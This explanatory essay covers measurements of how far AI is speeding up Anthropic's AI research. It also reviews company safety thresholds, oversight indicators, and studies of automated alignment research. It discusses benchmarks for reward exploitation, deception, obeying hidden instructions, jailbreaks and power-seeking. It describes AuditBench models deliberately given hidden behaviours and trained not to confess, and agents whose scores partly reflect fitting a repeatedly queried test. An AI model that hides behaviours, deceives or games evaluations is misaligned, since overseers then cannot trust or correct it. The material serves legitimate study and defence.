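Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That judgement also draws on evidence other than the index, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain, and it notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.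 (In a companion review, METR also called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.)

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Supporting this estimate requires ruling out other causes and showing that AI's help is large enough to account for that share.

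Faster growth in training compute is the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR had internal data on training compute and is confident that this wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check those data, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some public support. In it, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Mythos Preview could be an exception, as some outsiders suspected that its training run was unusually large.

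Human effort is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and the staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

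The acceleration may also have come from a training method that Anthropic adopted late. A comment in nostalgebraist's *Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards the successful attempts. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, which is also visible in the public ECI. Each company has had one roughly twofold speed-up. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's, so nostalgebraist questions whether they are needed to explain Anthropic's.

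This objection seems strong because it explains both changes with a cause that everyone accepts for the first. But similar changes can have different causes, so it doesn't show that AI contributed little. A late start with reinforcement learning would probably change the slope once, while help from steadily better AI should make the slope keep rising. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

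Even if AI was the main cause of any speedup, for now it mostly helps by making researchers faster. Researchers told METR that they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs of this.

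In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much more productive researchers would have to be for overall progress to double without more training compute. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast if algorithms account for two-thirds of overall progress, and 3 times as fast if they account for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour exponent is 0.5, so researchers would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive.

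Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts today's uplift at perhaps 10, and notes that this fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. METR treats the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. The polls also measure speed on a set of tasks that may include many Cadillac tasks. Kwa's central estimate of uplift in the spring was only 2.5. An increase to 10 by October is possible, especially since Kwa counted only help with code, but it would be remarkably fast.

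Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts METR's 80% as a starting point but argues that AI shouldn't get all the credit for it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, a sensible company will also give them about *K* times as much experiment compute, because their additional ideas would otherwise go untested. Greenblatt's formula then gives

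*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*,

so labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. AI's share of the whole acceleration falls from 80% to 44%, with 36% due to experiment compute and 20% to everything else. One of METR's interviewees fits this account, having said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks and that code no longer was.

Tadepalli assumes that additional compute doesn't get more expensive as Anthropic uses more of it. If it does, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI's share would be larger. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%.

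The two percentages partly measure different things. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, the speed-up from that compute would also disappear without AI, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli's 44% is closer to what AI would have achieved if experiment compute had kept growing as before, so it is more relevant to a government that wants to slow progress by restricting chips. But Tadepalli infers the added compute from Anthropic's incentives, and data on how much the company added would be much better evidence.

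The choice also affects how much uplift is required. By Greenblatt's formula, 80% of a doubling requires researchers to be about 4.2 times as productive, while 44% requires only 2.5 times, which matches Kwa's estimate for the spring.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence that progress has sped up, but very little of the evidence about the cause. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Such data could help separate the effect of AI assistance from that of a late start with reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but outsiders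 still have to take METR's word for the 80% figure.

METR disclosed several other reasons for caution. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

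There is some indirect reason to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz notes that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People's conclusions from confidential evidence are more convincing when the evidence changed their minds. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

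### Compute efficiency as a second measure

An index shows how much models have improved, whether through better methods or more computing power. *Compute efficiency* measures only the improvement in methods. If a company can train a model as good as last year's with a quarter of the computing power, its methods have become four times as efficient. Multiplying this gain by the growth in training compute gives the growth in *effective compute*.

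Suppose algorithmic efficiency quadruples every year and training compute doubles. Effective compute then grows eightfold a year, which is two doublings from efficiency and one from training compute. If algorithmic progress becomes twice as fast, efficiency doubles four times a year instead of twice. Effective compute then doubles five times a year instead of three, so overall progress is 1.67 times as fast.

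Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. If it accounts for nine-tenths of progress instead of Greenblatt's two-thirds, the same fourfold uplift would make overall progress slightly more than twice as fast, rather than 1.75 times as fast. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with Tadepalli's argument, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms even if the final training runs are fairly small.

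To measure efficiency, a company needs a way to tell that two models are equally good. One option is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend since GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, that a company wouldn't cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's trend. Each company measures loss with its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two trends but not their levels.

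Loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan's examples show how much this can be.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is about a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan adds that a company can change its loss figure by altering its training or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

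Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A company that tests the method only on small models will see little benefit. Comparing old and new methods at today's scale will show the fourfold gain, but part of that gain depends on having built much larger computers.

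If past efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs, they overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. That matters for predicting whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, and training runs grow little in that time, so the distortion is probably small. Davidson wants the companies to publish the data needed to check this. Anthropic showed METR its estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are among the evidence it redacted.

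## Company thresholds and wider indicators of automation

AI companies watch for acceleration because it would leave everyone less time to deal with other risks. Suppose a government needs 18 months to notice a dangerous capability and bring a rule into force. If the pace of AI progress doubles, models will improve in those 18 months as much as they would have in three years at the old pace, and the government may be regulating models that companies have already replaced.

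Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, treats automated AI R&D as a threat partly because acceleration could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up work on dangerous capabilities more than work on defences against them. It could also do the reverse, for example if forecasting attacks is easier to automate than planning them. Automated researchers may also produce experiments and code faster than people can review them.

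Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among those who signed a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces the statement.

### What a threshold has to specify

An *acceleration threshold* is a level of AI-driven speed-up at which a company has said it will take further safety measures. To apply one, the company needs to know which quantity to measure, which period to compare it with, how long the faster pace must last, and how much of the speed-up must be due to AI.

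Anthropic's current version took effect on July 8, 2026. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also meets it if AI's overall capabilities start improving twice as fast.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

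The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models, so the company can't use an unusually slow period as the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its average from March 2024 to October 2025. The index gained 15 points a year in that period and 29 afterwards, according to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary. If Anthropic's fastest extended rate without AI's help had been 18 points a year, a pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

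The choice of baseline can make a big difference, even when the baseline is fixed. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 used the average for 2018 to 2024, which the company put at a 35-fold increase in effective compute each year. Doubling that pace would have meant two years of growth in one, an increase of more than a thousandfold.

The current policy sets no minimum duration for the faster pace, and Anthropic can count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. AI must plausibly play a substantial role, as distinct from hiring or additional compute, though the policy doesn't define "substantial" as a percentage. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

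### Three companies, three thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made different choices. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "substantially" faster |
| Compared with | the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without much AI help | 2024 | historical rates |
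| Duration | not stated | several months | not stated |
| AI's role | plausibly substantial | the model causes the speed-up | developers have used AI to speed up the work |
| Main response | security projects, monitoring, alignment tests, Risk Reports | halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | tighter security and a safety review |

OpenAI's example is achieving, in about four weeks, an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3. A model reaches the lower level of OpenAI's framework if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the September version has no number.

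A company whose progress had doubled could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while being far from OpenAI's. OpenAI's response is the strictest of the three, but it comes late. If a company is progressing at five times its old pace and takes a month to confirm the speed-up, it makes five months' worth of progress at the old pace during that month.

Anthropic would act earlier but promises less. It plans to do ambitious research on security, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems, and improve internal testing of its safeguards. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including that each developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but it won't commit to meeting these if competitors don't. It promises that if it has a clear lead with a model above the threshold, it will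 delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has that lead.

The companies also promise different disclosures. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. OpenAI commits in its framework to publishing test results with major releases. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

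Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model above the threshold and has significant redactions. If Anthropic decides that no model has crossed the threshold, the review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

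METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

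In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's position makes sense if the threshold applies only once the company's best estimate reaches 2. The estimate was below 2, and the company thought a correction would probably lower it further. But it couldn't rely on test scores to settle the question, because its clearest evaluations had saturated, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

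The remaining measures of the company's best internal model, known as Model 2, were also mixed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so either the test is noisy or Mythos 5 was worse at this work than its predecessor. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give it a wide range of general skills.

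By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

### A sharp line and a noisy estimate

METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the July figure of 1.97 was about as uncertain, with errors equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale, then without any other information the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. If the estimate had been 2.03, the chance would have been about 54%. A company that applies the threshold to its best estimate would have to change its answer from no to yes on almost the same evidence.

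To be 95% sure whether it had crossed the threshold, the company would need an estimate below about 1.54 or above about 2.60. Between those figures, one person can truthfully report that the best estimate is below the threshold, and another that the company may have crossed it. Anthropic's public report and METR's review differ in roughly this way.

A company could avoid some of this by deciding in advance to treat the threshold as crossed unless it is, say, at least 90% sure that it isn't. With the same amount of noise, it would have to act on any estimate above about 1.63. This would produce more false alarms. For example, a company whose true speed-up was 1.5 would have to act about 30% of the time. That seems acceptable if the response is more monitoring and an outside review, but less so if the response is to halt development.

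Even with a more precise estimate, it would be unclear what the threshold means. Cotra summarises it as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. But the pace must also be double the rate Anthropic would expect, which most naturally means the rate expected without significant help from AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times the old one. On this reading, the threshold is about 2.4 times the old pace, so a company at 2 times would fall short. Hiring more people would raise the expected rate and make the threshold harder to reach.

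Anthropic both writes this rule and applies it. The August report lists an updated threshold for AI R&D among the changes since the previous report, and the current policy took effect only a week before the date the report covers. Mowshowitz considers the new wording harder to parse but fine. He expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing it. If so, the threshold mostly prompts companies to use their judgement, and outsiders need more evidence than a company's statement about whether a model has crossed it.

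### Fourteen indicators

Chan and colleagues, at the research organisation GovAI, proposed a broader set of measurements in March 2026 to track the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Oversight means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

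A company may have enough skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools for oversight but still skip reviews to save time. Automation can narrow or widen the gap in oversight. AI agents leave detailed logs and can help check each other's work. But they may make errors that people struggle to notice, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to review it.

The fourteen indicators fall into four groups.

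| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | scores on AI R&D tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency |
| Surveys | staff views on AI use and productivity; AI use in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | researchers' use of time; defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
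| Organisation | number and performance of researchers; uses of compute; capital share of spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

*Researcher time* shows how work has changed without relying on anyone's memory. Software would classify what is on researchers' screens as, for example, writing code, designing experiments, directing an agent or reviewing its output. A large shift from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. Review time also indicates how much oversight there is, but it has to be compared with the amount of work to review. If researchers double their reviewing time while agents produce four times as much code, each line gets half as much review time on average. The software can't record thinking done on a walk, and many employees will dislike having their screens tracked.

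The *capital share* is spending on compute as a percentage of all AI R&D spending. A company that spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on researchers has a capital share of 60%. If it raises its compute spending to $1.6 billion and still spends $400 million on researchers, the share rises to 80%. This could mean that agents do more of the research, or that the company is training larger models. Data on how the company uses its compute would help distinguish the two, because more automation should increase the fraction used to run models internally. The capital share could also fall during automation if the company pays its remaining researchers much more.

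To measure *AI use in high-stakes decisions*, a company would survey the people who approve large training runs, divide compute between teams or decide whether to release a model. They would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also report how crucial AI's contribution was and who checked it. Companies could add these questions to their existing approval forms. The answers would be subjective, and people may not want to admit how much they relied on AI.

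*Defects in AI-made work* are the most direct measure of the oversight gap. The company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and logs from monitoring training runs, and record what review each received, how severe any defects were and when they were found. But less oversight can lower the measured defect rate, because reviewers miss more defects. Suppose agents produce 1,000 code changes, 100 of them faulty, and reviewers catch 60. A year later, 300 of 2,000 changes are faulty, but hurried reviewers again catch only 60. The measured defect rate has fallen from 6% to 3%, while the true rate has risen from 10% to 15%. Carefully auditing a small sample and counting defects found later would both reduce this problem.

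To compare *safety gains with capability gains*, a company could track AI's scores on safety and capabilities tasks separately, or ask its safety and capabilities teams how much AI helps them. If AI triples the useful output of the capabilities teams but raises that of the safety teams by only half, the ratio of safety work to capabilities work halves. The company could compensate by moving people or compute to safety. However, Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks specific to safety research still need development. Self-reports from different teams may also be wrong by different amounts.

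### Reading two indicators together

Suppose a company makes 100 high-stakes decisions a year, and an AI analysis is crucial in 10 of them. If 2% of those analyses have a serious defect that nobody catches, the company can expect one decision every five years to depend on a faulty analysis.

Now suppose AI becomes crucial in 60 decisions a year and the defect rate rises to 5%. The expected number rises to 3 a year, fifteen times as many as before. It would be 1.2 with only the wider use of AI, and 0.5 with only the higher defect rate. Someone who sees only one of the two indicators could greatly underestimate the problem.

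The combination can also be reassuring. If AI is crucial in 60 decisions but only 0.3% of its analyses have an uncaught defect, the expected number is 0.18, slightly lower than at the start. (These sums assume that analyses for important decisions are as error-prone as the ones the company sampled. People probably check the important ones more carefully, but those may also be harder to get right.)

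### Who should see the data

Publishing all of these figures would let the most people check them, but some reveal a company's strategy or weaknesses. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share benchmark scores and productivity surveys fairly willingly, but consider data on AI use in high-stakes decisions among the most sensitive. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for this data, as well as for subversion incidents, uses of compute and the capital share. Outside researchers could estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources.

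Governments could also publish averages for the whole industry. If there are only two companies, each could work out the other's figure from the average. When more companies are included, a serious change at one of them may barely affect the average. For example, if AI's share of crucial decisions rises from 10% to 60% at one of five companies and stays at 10% at the others, the average rises only to 20%.

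Independent auditors can see sensitive data without making it public, but the value of their work depends on the terms they work under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, that Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact anything in it, though Anthropic made no redactions. For its November work on acceleration, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important to its findings. METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. It acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

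Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for compulsory reviews. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they receive a nearly unredacted report, and they publish their opinion on whether the public redactions are reasonable. At least 200 employees also see the full version and can object if the public one is misleading. These protections are useful, but the review again depends on Anthropic deciding that a model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz would rather have Congress subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested, to see METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows.

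California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state keeps those summaries confidential. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a company can probably comply without giving any figure for AI acceleration.

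SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms let a company build more capable models without reaching that threshold, so faster algorithmic progress could cause the law to miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements a year later. The requirements apply mainly to models put on the European market, so they may not cover a model like Model 2, which Anthropic planned to use only internally.

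## Alignment benchmarks with a measurable score

Capabilities researchers can often tell from a test score whether an idea worked, but alignment researchers must first turn a question such as "does this model tell people what they want to hear?" into a task that can be scored.

A tester could collect questions with known answers, have a simulated user insist on a wrong answer to each, and count how often the model sticks to the right one. Suppose new training raises this score from 60% to 80%. The model is safer only if the simulated users resemble real ones, the training didn't simply teach it the test, the improvement holds in other conversations, and the model hasn't become worse in another way, such as by contradicting users who are right. This last problem is easy to overlook because the score can miss it. For example, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test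 of refusing harmful ones.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with automated researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments with little or no human help. The agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one by labelling its training examples, some of them wrongly. The weak model stands for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Ideally, the strong model still ends up better than the weak one, because it already has most of the knowledge and only needs to learn what the task is.

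The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student taught by weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three-quarters of the gap.

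Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models and a task that amounts to predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared their findings and code. Within five days they had a method that recovered 97%. In the example above, recovering 23% of the gap would mean getting 64.6% of the questions right, and recovering 97% would mean getting 79.4% right. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the same figures.

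The agents could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so the 97% partly reflects what they had learned about that particular test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks, changing only the methods' settings. The better one recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the code results worse.

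In a trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models.) The method uses the strong model's own judgments to correct the teacher's labels, and Sonnet 4's judgments on the company's data were too weak to correct much. The researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting these judgments and suspect that a better one might work. So far, the methods have transferred to some tasks but not to a production model.

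### Did the agents just try more things?

People might have done as well as the agents if they had run as many experiments. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. So the experiment doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's.

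The variety of the attempts evidently mattered as well as their number. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without separate starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 69% of the gap, a little under three times as much as the human baseline. When the agents did have separate directions, some of the variety came from the people who wrote those directions.

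Anthropic accepts much of the objection and treats it as good news, since running many quick experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That seems right for this task, where each training run took less than two hours. Nine agents can finish 400 two-hour experiments in under four days. If each experiment took two weeks, they would need 89 weeks, and which ones they tried first would matter a great deal.

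### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader job. The agents had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour that already have public benchmarks. The score was *safety headroom closed*:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

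A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half of its headroom, the distance to a perfect score, and so does one that improves from 90% to 95%. This measure is stricter than the gap recovered, which compares the student with the best result the same model could reach using correct answers. A perfect score may be impossible for any model, so April's 97% isn't comparable with the August results.

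Each failure had three to five scores, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three scores gets 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. If any score doesn't improve, the method gets zero.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and saw the score. They weren't allowed to use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The table shows the best method for each failure, along with the best idea from a group of experienced safety researchers. Ideas that failed a check on the model's general abilities count as zero, and a dash means nobody proposed an idea.

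| Failure | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed reward | 96% | 0% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 51% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2% |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Violating privacy | 57% | – |
| Seeking power | 41% | 0% |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – |
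| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

The agents also had to avoid damaging the models' knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions. The check was lenient, because a method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The researchers first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but have since dropped "reliably" from the title and now describe general capability in the abstract as "largely" preserved.

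### The behavioural audit and larger models

Models trained with the best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Petri, an open-source tool, was a more demanding test. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge rates the worst thing the model did from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

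The size of the improvement varied a lot. Chen and colleagues report that in three-turn conversations, the winning method for hidden instructions cut the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, while the winning method for deception cut it only from 7.5 to about 5.7. If 1 counts as perfect, these methods closed about 86% and 28% of the gap to a perfect score on the audit, compared with 79% and 82% on the benchmarks. So the benchmarks probably made the deception method look much better than it was. This may be because the benchmark scores for deception all came from parts of a single benchmark, while those for hidden instructions came from two.

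For both failures, the researchers also audited a method from the middle of the ranking. It did as well as the top-ranked method on deception and was only 0.4 points behind on hidden instructions. This is weak evidence, because they tested just four methods per failure, but it suggests that the last points gained on a benchmark may make little difference to audit results.

The gains also held on larger models, including, for deception, one with 4.5 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). This is a useful test, but the largest models had about 14 billion parameters, and methods that work at that size can still fail on a frontier model, as April's did on Sonnet 4.

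A separate trial came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The researchers add that the comparison covers only these ten failures and provides little evidence about the model's overall alignment.

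### Agents and experienced researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They earned $150 an hour and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run by five agents costs at most $960, not counting the chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea.

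The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Some of the agents' advantage is luck. If 150 equally good methods have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 8 points better than it is. But luck can't explain a lead of 67% to 10% on jailbreaks. Feedback is the more likely reason, since a researcher who learned that an idea had scored 10% would change it. The scoring also puts first attempts at a disadvantage, because a lack of improvement on any one benchmark reduces the total to zero.

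The gap was smaller on deception, where the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. One human idea closed 68% of the headroom but failed the check on general abilities.

The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents don't need an expert's idea to get started on these problems, which have a large literature. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. These runs don't show that agents could do without guidance on a problem that nobody has written about.

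### Faults that someone planted

Alignment research includes discovering failures that nobody has thought to look for, as well as training away known ones. It is hard to score an investigator without knowing what there was to find, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted the faults themselves.

Researchers trained 56 copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess. There is one copy for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and method of training against confession.

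An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
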